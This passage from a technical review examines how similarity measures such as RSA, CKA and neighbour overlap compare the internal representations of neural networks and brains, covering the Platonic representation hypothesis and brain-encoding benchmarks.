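### Noise in the input and noise in the weights

Whether a need for reliability rules out strange hidden geometries depends on where the noise enters. Noise ξ added to the input reaches the output as W₂W₁ξ. Only the product of the two layers matters, so Q cancels again, and two networks with very different hidden layers can be equally robust to a noisy sensor. Good performance on new data doesn't determine the geometry either. Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset include ones with almost arbitrary hidden representations.

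Noise in the weights has a different effect. An error in a second-layer weight is multiplied by a hidden activation, so large activations make it worse. An error in a first-layer weight passes through the second layer, so large second-layer weights make that worse. If we scale the noise so that the two effects count equally, the added error is, apart from a constant, proportional to

average of ‖h‖² + ‖W₂‖².

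In the example, let p and l each have a variance of 1 and let Q = diag(q, 1). The sum is then (q² + 1) + (1/q² + 1). It equals 4 when q is 1 and about 102 when q is either 10 or 0.1, so stretching or shrinking a direction makes the network more fragile. Encoding an irrelevant feature also adds to ‖h‖² without improving the output. Rotating the hidden layer preserves lengths, so it changes neither the sum nor the similarity matrix. The most robust networks for a given task and dataset therefore all have the same similarity matrix, and Braun and colleagues call the representations in these networks task-specific.

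Tests on the digit classifier were consistent with this. The team expanded the trained network in ways that left its output unchanged, for example by rescaling units or adding units with no outgoing weights. Weight noise then damaged the expanded versions sooner than the original. Duplicating units did less harm, since the copies partly averaged out the noise.

Even so, an efficient network's geometry depends on what it minimises. Networks that minimise the total size of their weights have one similarity matrix, and networks that minimise hidden activity and second-layer weights generally have another. Comparing one of each gives an imperfect RSA score even though they compute the same function.

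### Half the variance for the easy feature

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a mismatch between geometry and function in networks trained in the usual way. Each network received 32 bits and had two outputs. The easy output copied one bit, while the hard one was 1 when an odd number of four other bits were 1, and 0 otherwise. The networks learned both perfectly, including for inputs they had not trained on.

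The team then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature could explain. In a 2025 discussion of the results, Lampinen and colleagues reported that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard feature about 5%. The network relied on both features. Shifting the activations along either feature's direction could reverse that feature's output for every test input without affecting the other output. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because it took up less of the variance.

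Many standard methods treat variance as a sign of importance, so they give a lopsided picture of such a layer:

- Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance. With only the top two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but was at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four. A plot of the first two components shows two neat clusters, sorted by the easy feature.
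- Regression scores usually measure the share of variance explained. A model that contained only the easy feature would explain about ten times as much of this layer as one that contained only the hard feature.
- RSA and CKA compare distances or dot products, which large directions dominate. Suppose a layer contains only two independent features, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. Its CKA with a layer that has only the easy feature is 10/√101, or 0.995. With a layer that has only the hard feature, it is 1/√101, or 0.10.

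The last calculation explains why a network trained on both features can look almost identical to one trained on the easy feature alone. In some comparisons, two networks trained on the same hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features.

The bias arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to take up more variance. It also arises because there are more ways to compute a hard feature. In the earlier example, an object faces the centre of the picture when exactly one of s (it is in the left half) and n (it faces left) is 1. One network can compute this with the hidden units max(0, s + n − 1) and max(0, 1 − s − n), and another with max(0, s − n) and max(0, n − s).

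| Object | s, n | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right half, faces right | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right half, faces left | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Left half, faces right | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Left half, faces left | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first network outputs 1 minus the sum of its units, and the second outputs the sum. Both are right in all four cases, but the CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.2. The first network gives the same vector to the two objects that face the centre, while the second gives the same vector to the two that face away. Each layer loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no function, linear or not, can convert either layer into the other. The low score correctly indicates that the networks take different steps, but it does not mean that they solve different problems.

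Lampinen and colleagues tested these two causes by training some networks on the hard feature first and by counting all the variance that any pattern of the four relevant bits could explain. The gap disappeared only when they made both changes.

The bias can also favour features that are harder to learn. When trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape, ordinary convolutional networks and ResNets both learned colour fastest, but colour accounted for the most variance in the ordinary networks and shape for the most in the ResNets. We therefore can't correct a similarity score by assuming that simple features are inflated. CCA has another problem because it gives every direction equal weight. If a network has two yes-or-no outputs, only two dimensions of its last hidden layer affect the output, but CCA would give all the other dimensions the same weight as those two.

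Nobody knows whether brains, which learn by different rules and have to limit their energy use, have a similar bias. If they do, a network could match most of the recorded activity by sharing only the brain's simplest features, and a noise ceiling based on agreement between individuals might not reveal what the network was missing.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, separates representation from computation to an extreme degree. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme that could perform arbitrary computations.

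A scheme that Marten van Dijk, Gentry and others published in 2010 uses only whole numbers. To encrypt a bit b, choose a secret odd number K and compute

c = Km + 2r + b,

with new random numbers m and r each time. To decrypt c, divide it by K and check whether the remainder is odd (b = 1) or even (b = 0). With K = 101, one encryption of the bit 1 is 101 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 714, and another is 101 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 1 = 407. Their sum is 1,121, which leaves a remainder of 10 and so decrypts to 0, the XOR of 1 and 1. Their product is 290,598, which leaves 21 and decrypts to 1, the AND of 1 and 1. Together with the constant 1, XOR and AND are enough to build any logical circuit. Real schemes use vastly larger numbers and take extra steps to stop the remainders from growing too large.

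If an experimenter recorded these numbers without knowing K, neither a linear decoder nor a similarity matrix would reveal the bits, because the same bit gives a different number each time. This would be true even though every step of the program depends on the bits. Two computers that ran the same program with different keys would also look unrelated.

### What narrows the options in practice

Defenders of representational comparisons can reply that the strange solutions are irrelevant because brains and trained networks face constraints that make them impractical. Homomorphic encryption is slow, synapses are noisy, spikes use energy, and training often penalises large weights. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* sorts such constraints by which changes of representation they prevent. Any penalty on activity or weights makes the overall scale matter, which rules out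 changes like Q = diag(10, 1). A penalty on squared activity still allows rotation, because rotation preserves the sum of squares, but other common penalties don't allow it.

Different constraints favour different codes. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) compares the effects of small weights, low activity and robustness to noise in networks that have to remember a stimulus. Keeping the weights small pushes a network towards the simplest solution, in which input, memory and readout all use one direction in latent space. Robustness to noise limits how far a network can reduce its activity. Networks trained for both robustness and moderately low activity best matched the misaligned codes of a motor area of the cortex. A network trained without those pressures could therefore perform the same task with a different geometry.

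*Contravariance Theory* gives a stronger reply for hard tasks. It proves that if two networks are about as small as such a task allows, and their last layers are linearly equivalent, then all their earlier layers are too. Networks related by Q fit this result because Q is a linear map, even though CKA would rate them as different. Networks this small lack the spare capacity that the elephants and the useless extra units require. But large networks usually have plenty of it, and brains may too, so it is unclear how closely the theorem applies to either.

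The similarities researchers find could support this reply, but Lampinen and colleagues offer a less favorable explanation. Systems may mainly share the easiest features, which dominate the geometry of each system's representations whether or not they matter most.

### Two meanings of "functional"

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proved a result that seems to contradict Braun and colleagues: representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. They call two layers Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task Y if

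I(Z₂;Y|Z₁) = I(Z₁;Y|Z₂) = 0.

In words, once we know one layer, the other gives no further information about the correct answer Y. Representational similarity is the same condition with the input X in place of Y. The correct answer is a function of the input, so two layers with the same information about the input must have the same information about the answer. The converse is false, because two layers can have the same information about the answer but differ in what other information they keep about the input.

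The result also holds when decoders are restricted, for example to linear ones. If a linear map M turns layer h′ into layer h without loss, then a readout w·h equals (Mᵀw)·h′, which is a linear readout of h′. Linear decoders can therefore solve any task from h′ that they can solve from h.

This is compatible with the network whose second layer had its sign reversed. Almudévar and Ortega's definition concerns what an ideal new decoder could extract from a layer, whereas Braun and colleagues' concerns what the network itself outputs. A new decoder does equally well on the two hidden layers, because they are identical, but the networks' own outputs are opposites. The examples from this section show how the two meanings come apart:

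| Pair of networks | CKA | What a new linear decoder can extract | The networks' own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and stretched by Q | 0.71 | The same | The same |
| Second layer W₂ and −W₂ | 1 | The same | Opposite |
| Two ways to detect a centre-facing object | 0.20 | The same for that question, but not for others | The same |
| Easy and hard features, and easy feature alone | 0.995 | The hard feature only from the first network | Only the first gives the hard feature |

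CKA measures similarity in the first sense, since Harvey and colleagues showed that it measures how well the best readouts newly fitted to each system agree. They also say that similar geometry may imply little about the functions two systems perform.

The guarantee covers only layers that carry exactly the same information. Otherwise, a score just short of perfect can hide the loss of a whole feature, as the last row of the table shows. In that row, a linear map from the easy-only layer explains 10/11, or 91%, of the variance in the other layer, but no decoder can recover the hard feature from the easy-only layer.

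In experiments on 12,459 pairs of layers from image classifiers, Almudévar and Ortega found that functional similarity became almost certain as representational similarity approached 1. But they compared only networks trained on the same dataset. Such networks usually need the same features, so the test was unlikely to include a pair of layers with similar representations but different functions.

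### Stitching one network to another

The functional scores in those experiments came from model stitching, which may not test a network's own computation. Stitching connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable layer, usually linear, and leaves everything else frozen. If the combined network performs as well as the second did alone, researchers often conclude that the two original networks encode similar information.

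In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to classify grey handwritten digits, which it did with 99.0% accuracy. They then stitched the colour network to the late layers of the digit network, using a connecting layer trained on the colour patches. The combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy. The connecting layer only had to send each colour to a region that the late layers assign to one of the ten digits. Even random vectors worked, provided they formed ten clusters. A successful stitch therefore shows that the late layers can use the first network's activations once the connecting layer has transformed them, but not that the two networks rely on the same properties of the input.

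Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, therefore made the test stricter by training the connecting layer on synthetic images that the first network represents almost exactly as it does real ones. If the second network depends on something the first does not encode, it will respond differently to the synthetic images than to the real ones, and the stitch will fail. By this test, image classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes were less similar to ordinary classifiers than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

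Comparing the geometry of many versions of each network can still provide evidence about the steps of a computation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make these versions by altering parts of a network that don't affect how it solves the task. They then check whether each version resembles the original network more than it resembles a second network. The score is 0 if it always does and 1 if it does only half the time, in which case the two networks probably use the same algorithm.

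Sun and Toneva tested this on networks they had programmed to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. Scores were high for versions of the same program, averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs, and fell to 0.01 between sorting programs and those that looked for duplicates. The method separated algorithms that produce nearly the same outputs, which a single CKA score can't be relied on to do. But it requires knowing which parts of a system one can alter without changing the algorithm. Sun and Toneva knew this for their own programs, and for the language models they also tested, they took it from earlier studies. For a brain area, an experimenter would have to find this out by intervening.

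## Whether different networks arrive at the same encoding

If networks with different designs, training objectives and kinds of input kept arriving at the same geometry, one possible explanation would be that they learn about the same world. A photograph of a street and a written description of it both depend on what is in the street, so networks that learn enough from photographs and from text might end up encoding the street in the same way. A brain that learned from the same world should then share much of that encoding. Similar geometry doesn't prove, however, that two networks compute alike.

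### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and the hypothesis treats images and texts as the shadows.

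Their main score is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each stimulus, they list the 10 other stimuli whose activation vectors are closest to its own in the first network, do the same for the second network, and calculate the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If 4 of the 10 neighbours match, the stimulus scores 0.4. The final score is the average over all stimuli.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models this way. Those that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. To compare vision models with language models, they gave the vision models photographs from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, so row i of each activation table stood for the same subject. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

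They give several reasons to expect this. Each task a network has to solve rules out some encodings, so fewer remain for a network that solves many tasks. If one of the remaining encodings is best, a larger network is more likely to find it. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which should keep large networks from using their spare capacity for complicated encodings such as Braun and colleagues' elephants.

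Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence is certain. It consists of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one sentence. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs, much as many self-supervised methods do. The best solution has

h(a)·h(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If a and b each have a probability of 0.01 and occur together with probability 0.0004, they do so four times as often as chance would produce, and the logarithm is 1.39. The pictures of two events occur together exactly as often as the sentences do. A network that learns from pictures and one that learns from sentences therefore arrive at the same similarity matrix, apart from the constant, which centering removes.

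The proof depends on the one-to-one match between pictures and sentences. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph contains, no photograph conveys a belief in free speech, and touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. Huh and colleagues accept that networks can share only the information that their inputs share. Consistent with this, more detailed captions brought the language models closer to the vision models. But in the main comparison the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

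### How unrelated codes come to look alike

Similarity scores can also rise with model size for reasons that have nothing to do with the world. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two such reasons, wider layers and more layers.

To see the effect of width, suppose two networks assign random vectors to the same 1,000 stimuli. Each vector has 1,000 numbers, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so the two codes have nothing in common. In each network's similarity matrix, a diagonal entry compares a stimulus with itself and is about 1,000. An off-diagonal entry compares two different stimuli and typically has a size of about √1,000, or 32. The squares of the 1,000 diagonal entries add up to about 1,000 × 1,000², or a billion. The squares of the million or so off-diagonal entries average about 1,000, so they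 also add up to about a billion.

Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between two networks' matrices of similarities between stimuli. Even if the codes are unrelated, the diagonals match, since every stimulus resembles itself in any code, while the products of the off-diagonal entries roughly cancel. The score for d units and n stimuli is therefore about d/(n + d). With 1,000 stimuli, that is 0.09 for 100 units, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.89 for 8,000. By contrast, the overlap of 10 nearest neighbours for unrelated codes averages 10/999, or about 0.01, however wide the layers are.

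The number of layers matters because researchers don't know in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so they usually compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. By chance alone, the highest of 1,600 scores is likely to be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by calibrating each score against shuffled data:

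1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each photograph goes with a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5% of the scores.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

Shuffling breaks the link between photographs and captions but doesn't change the networks' width or number of layers, so τ includes the effects of width and depth. If s is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2.

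They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned photographs. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for the overlap of neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Since 0.45 is not negligible, calibration weakens the case for a shared overall geometry but does not refute it.

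A version of CKA that responds mainly to small distances showed no similarity after calibration. The models thus increasingly had the same stimuli as neighbours, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and call it "Aristotelian" after Aristotle's writing on relations.

### Neighbours, distances and categories

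Neighbour overlap covers only nearby stimuli and ignores exact distances, and either difference could explain why its results contrast with those of CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with a measure that covers the whole set of stimuli but ignores exact distances. For each model, the researchers joined all 1,024 stimuli with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted how many of its 1,023 links also occurred in the other model's tree. After calibration, this overlap rose with model ability much as neighbour overlap did.

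They then gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂|/t),

where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and t sets the tolerance. With t = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight from 1 to about 0.4. At that setting, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap 35%. With t = 0.01, both kept less than 6%. Some fall is inevitable when the test gets stricter. The better evidence is that the rise with model ability also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge in structure (which stimuli have links) much more than in geometry (how long the links are), at both local and global scales.

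But the tree reflects less global structure than it seems to. A minimum spanning tree always links each stimulus to its nearest neighbour. At most two stimuli can share such a link, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links join nearest neighbours. This may be why the tree and neighbour scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across model pairs.

The distance to a stimulus's nearest neighbours also depends on how many stimuli there are to choose from. In a set of 1,024, the 10 nearest are the nearest 1%, and a car's neighbours may be whatever other vehicles are in the set. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 queries and searched for neighbours in larger collections. The overlap between the neighbours in the vision model DINOv2 and those in a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In their example of a car photograph,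 the vision model's nearest neighbour in a dense collection might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make and model.

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the measure itself doesn't explain the low score between vision and language. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours at every collection size, instead of the nearest 10 items, the score between vision and language stayed stable. The local agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration therefore seems to concern broad categories. An overlap of 0.008 is far above chance, which is less than one in a million for 10 neighbours among 15 million items, but far below what a shared encoding would produce.

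The tendency of stronger language models to overlap more with DINOv2 has also weakened. It was no longer clear with a million items and 10 neighbours. In the original small set, newer language models did not follow the earlier trend when Koepke and colleagues measured ability by tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. The trend partly continued for tests of text prediction and everyday common sense.

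Captions that leave out too much could lower the agreement between vision and language models, so Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. RSA scores between vision and language models then reached only 51 to 58% of the scores between vision models, while CKA scores reached 83 to 92%. The two measures differ so much because three directions carried 80% of CKA's weight, and the models mostly shared them.

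The same data complicate the conclusion that vision and language share coarse structure but not fine structure. When Koepke and colleagues compared only photographs within one category, such as one breed of dog, the RSA scores between vision and language models were 77 to 85% of those between vision models. The figure was about 84% when they compared category averages. With good captions, then, the structure within a category matched about as well as the structure among categories.

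Koepke and colleagues prefer the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's view that each animal lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists of differences in warmth and a bat's of echoes, and such worlds overlap only partly.

### Similarity before training

Calibration by shuffling shows whether two models are more alike than chance, but not whether training caused the similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 questions, then repeated the comparison with random weights. The average linear CKA was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for the untrained ones. Layer width may inflate both of these raw scores, but neighbour overlap was also lower for the trained models (0.435) than for the untrained ones (0.592). By chance, the overlap of 5 neighbours among 800 questions would be about 0.006.

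Training made these models less alike. Random networks of similar design tend to preserve the similarities among their inputs, as Cui and colleagues found for images, and questions of the same type share words and layout. Learning can then make the models less similar. If models converged because they modelled the world correctly, we would also expect trained models to be most alike on the questions they answer correctly. Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.830 for questions most models got right and 0.897 for those most got wrong, although the order was reversed for mathematics.

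These results weaken the case for treating a high raw score as evidence that a network has learned a model of reality. They do not show whether trained networks share something that untrained ones don't.

### What vision networks share

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for shared content one dimension at a time. They studied three sets of networks, one differing only in starting weights, another in architecture, and a third in training task. They split each layer's activations into principal components and tested how well regression could predict each component from other networks. They defined a component's universality as the median correlation across those networks. They also predicted each component from the fMRI responses of eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs.

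Most components appeared in only one network and not in the brain data. A few could be predicted from nearly every other network, and these were also the ones that could be predicted best from the brain data. The rank correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was 0.61 to 0.68. Components with high variance are usually more universal, which explains part of this correlation but not all of it, since it was still 0.29 to 0.40 after a correction for rank by variance.

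Next, Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its 10 or 5 most universal dimensions and repeated a standard RSA comparison with the visual cortex. The scores didn't fall, and on average they rose slightly. This is remarkable for networks with thousands of units, but it also means that a network could match the brain on only five broad dimensions and still score as well on RSA as the full network. Chen and Bonner had also discarded spatial information by keeping only the strongest response of each channel, so their result can't show whether networks and brains share the information about position that Hong and colleagues decoded from IT.

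Untrained networks also had universal dimensions, but these were much less similar to the brain. In the deepest layer, they reflected simple properties such as broad gradients of brightness. Their similarity matrix correlated at only 0.05 with one based on captions of the photographs, compared with 0.37 for those of trained networks. Training can therefore change what networks share, even when a single score for the whole layer is high before training.

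Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, examined the content of shared dimensions more closely. For each of 162 vision models, they decomposed a matrix of similarities among 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object into 50 dimensions. Each dimension is a list of non-negative numbers that measure how strongly it applies to each photograph. A dimension's universality is how well it matches, on average, its best-paired dimensions in the other models, corrected for chance.

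People then looked at the photographs with the highest values on 1,059 of these dimensions. They judged 80% of the most universal dimensions to be about meaning (such as animals or food) or about both meaning and appearance, and 78% of the least universal to be neither. The highest universality was only 0.54, though, compared with a median of 0.84 when the team repeated the decomposition for a single model. Universal dimensions also contributed no more to a model's similarity matrix than specific ones did, so a model's geometry contains much that other models don't share.

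Architecture, model size, accuracy and amount of training data did not explain which models had more universal dimensions. But among networks that had each learned a single visual task, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise.

Models with more universal dimensions predicted activity in macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. They were also better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The more universal half of a model's dimensions matched people's choice 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

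Mahner and colleagues suggest that such dimensions reflect the visual world rather than the design of any model. The dimensions could also come from human categories, since many of the models learned from labels or captions written by people, and the photographs came in groups of 12 for each kind of object. A second collection with more varied backgrounds and viewpoints gave a similar ranking of models, so the findings are less likely to be an accident of the original photographs, but this doesn't remove the influence of the labels.

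### Colour and pitch from text

Researchers can use language models to test how much human-like structure can come from people's words. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked three GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli, and compared the ratings with human data. The models received descriptions instead of the stimuli. Colours were given as hex codes such as #FF0000, whose digits specify the amounts of red, green and blue.

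| Domain | Correlation with people (best model) | Usual way to specify a stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | Frequency |
| Loudness | 0.89 | Decibels |
| Colour | 0.89 | Wavelength or hex code |
| Consonants | 0.57 | Letter or phonetic symbol |
| Taste | 0.54 | Name of a substance |
| Timbre | 0.42 | Name of an instrument |

GPT-3 generally rated two tones as less similar the further apart they were, but its ratings jumped at exactly 12 semitones, an octave, or a doubling of frequency. Western listeners also hear tones an octave apart as alike. A three-dimensional map of the ratings forms a spiral that makes one turn per octave. GPT-4's similarity ratings for colours produced the familiar colour wheel. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, but its advantage over the other models was no larger for colour than for pitch, so the images were probably not the main reason for that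 advantage.

These results concern the models' answers, and a model can answer correctly about octaves because its training text covered music theory. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its pitch ratings, its explanation referred to octaves and frequency ratios.

In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave open-weight language models short prompts containing a hex code, a frequency in hertz, or the name of a taste or emotion. At every layer, they compared the distances between activation vectors with human similarity judgments. Colours formed a ring that was clearest in the early to middle layers and faded towards the output. Tones formed an arc in order of frequency, without the spiral's turns. The taste layout appeared early and was unstable, while the emotion layout lasted into the late layers.

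*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for colour and attributes the fall to later layers preparing the next word. That explanation is plausible, but neither finding shows that the models use the ring, because neither was tested with an intervention.

The three domains with the highest correlations in the table are also the ones whose stimuli are specified by numbers, and the numbers may supply much of the geometry. If 1 stands for full strength, the hex code for red is (1, 0, 0), yellow is (1, 1, 0), green is (0, 1, 0), cyan is (0, 1, 1), blue is (0, 0, 1) and magenta is (1, 0, 1). The distance is 1 between adjacent hues, 1.41 between hues two steps apart, and 1.73 between opposite hues. Magenta is also 1 away from red, so the codes form a ring before any network processes them. The models evidently learn to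 read the digits. Among the completions that Singh and Chopra list for #9B081A is "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which matches the code. Likewise, a model could produce an arc of tones by doing little more than putting numbers in order.

The octave is harder to explain this way, since 262 and 523 are not close as numbers. Colour words are also better evidence than hex codes, because their spelling doesn't specify a hue. In the multilingual study, basic colour terms preserved the perceptual layout better than figurative or indirect names did. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the human layout of colours from language models, and a similar layout from how often colours occur near each other in photographs.

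"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" presents the similar arrangements of colours learned from text and from images as a case of two kinds of data leading to one reality, but their common source may be human colour vision, which reflects the world only indirectly. Wavelengths of light form a line, with red and violet far apart at the ends of the visible spectrum. The line closes into a colour wheel because of how human eyes and brains compare the responses of three types of cone. People who see colours this way wrote the text, and cameras record red, green and blue to suit the same cones. An animal with other receptors would sort the same lights differently.

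A human-like layout is thus weak evidence that a network encodes sensory input as people do. It shows that the training data or the format of the stimuli contained enough information to reconstruct the layout. Landau and Keren add that the layout doesn't determine what the states represent. A ring in a language model might represent hues, hex codes or the ways people use colour words.

The problem extends to vision networks, because the dimensions they share with one another and with the brain include categories that captions also convey. Chen and Bonner note that language models' vectors for captions can predict responses in high-level visual cortex, even though the models never process the pictures. A vision network's match with the brain is therefore better evidence of shared sensory coding for features on which a language model given good captions of the same pictures matches the brain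 less well, such as the exact position of an edge or the texture of a surface.

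## Predicting brain responses from network layers

RSA and CKA compare how two systems arrange a whole set of stimuli. An encoding model instead tests how well a network's activations predict the response of each recorded neuron or voxel. For example, it can test how well a layer of an image network predicts the responses of neurons in a monkey's IT cortex.

1. Show the same photographs to the monkey and the network. The monkey sees each one many times, so that averaging can reduce the noise in its responses.
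2. For each neuron, fit a weighted sum of the layer's activations, ŷ = Xw. A layer often has more units than there are photographs, so one usually minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², where y is the list of recorded responses and λ penalises large weights (ridge regression).
3. Use the weights to predict responses to photographs left out of the fit, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
4. Repeat for every neuron and layer. Choose λ and the best layer on separate data, so that networks with many layers gain no advantage.
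5. Divide each neuron's score by its noise ceiling, and report the median over neurons.

To derive the noise ceiling in step 5, let the recorded response be y = s + e, where s depends on the photograph and e is independent noise. Even a perfect model can predict only s, so the ceiling is the correlation between s and y, which is √(var(s)/var(y)). Repeating the experiment gives an estimate of var(s)/var(y), because this ratio is also the correlation between two independent recordings of the same neuron. If that correlation is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a model with a raw score of 0.4 gets a corrected score of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

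The correction becomes unstable when the ceiling is low. With a ceiling of 0.2, a raw score that reaches 0.25 by chance becomes 1.25, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex* (Ahmed, Downer and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports corrected scores for only the 253 most reliable of 1,718 recording sites. These scores describe the neurons that respond most consistently, which may also be the easiest to model.

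### What regression in one direction misses

Suppose a model has three units whose responses, a, b and c, are independent and each have a variance of 1, while a brain area has a single neuron that responds with 2a. A linear combination of the units with weights (2, 0, 0) predicts the neuron perfectly. Predicting the units from the neuron works perfectly for a but explains none of the variance in b or c, so the average variance explained across the three units is one third.

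A second model that had only feature a would also predict the neuron perfectly. The usual regression, from model to brain, therefore gives both models the same score, although the first has two features that the brain area lacks. CKA would give the first model a score of 1/√3, or about 0.58, and the second a score of 1. Chen and Bonner's test of universal dimensions included regression in the other direction, from brain to network.

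A high score in the usual direction, from network to brain, supports only the claim that a weighted sum of the layer's activations can largely reproduce the recorded responses to these stimuli.

### Vision after Brain-Score

In 2014, Daniel Yamins, Ha Hong and colleagues showed that networks trained to categorise objects could predict responses in V4 and IT better than earlier models with hand-designed features. They used brain data only to fit the final weighted sum that predicted the neurons' responses, not to train the networks. Four years later, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks object-recognition networks by their match to neural recordings and behaviour. At first, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to have higher Brain-Scores.

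Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) report in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that scores for predicting brain responses have levelled off or even fallen in several domains as networks improved. The largest gains came from a few changes in method, such as deeper networks and self-supervised learning. Larger training sets have brought networks closer to human behaviour but have not been enough to bring them closer to neural recordings. On common datasets from macaque IT and human fMRI, good models predict responses about 90% as well as one individual's brain predicts another's. Some of the levelling off may therefore come from old datasets that leave little room for improvement.

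A more worrying result comes from a measure that considers only the information a system needs to categorise objects. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) used recordings from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images of objects from eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in each system's latent space that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which shows how car-like or plane-like the image is for that system. They then correlated two systems' decision variables separately for cars and for planes, because any two systems that could tell cars from planes would have a high correlation if the categories were pooled. The final score averages 56 noise-corrected correlations, two for each of the 28 pairs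 of categories.

The two monkeys scored 0.57 with each other. The 43 networks trained on the standard ImageNet set averaged 0.29 with the monkeys, and more accurate networks tended to score lower (correlation −0.70). Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes averaged 0.27, and those trained on larger or multimodal datasets averaged 0.24. The networks resembled one another about as much as the monkeys resembled each other, so the networks seem to share solutions that differ from the monkeys'.

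Earlier studies of which images people and networks misclassify had found that more training data brings networks closer to people. Qian and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to the measure those studies used, Cohen's kappa. If two observers' accuracies differ by d, kappa can't exceed (1 − d)²/(1 + d²). A network that is 30 percentage points less accurate than people can therefore score at most 0.45, even if it fails on every image that they do. More training data can raise kappa just by narrowing the gap in accuracy.

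The evidence against the networks is limited. With two monkeys, the study has only one comparison between animals, based on about 100 neurons from each. The team also reduced every system to its 25 directions of greatest variance before looking for the decision direction. They report that this did not affect the results much, but variance is an unreliable guide to what a network uses, as Lampinen and colleagues found. Even so, the study does not support the idea that a better classifier is automatically a better model of IT.

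### Hearing

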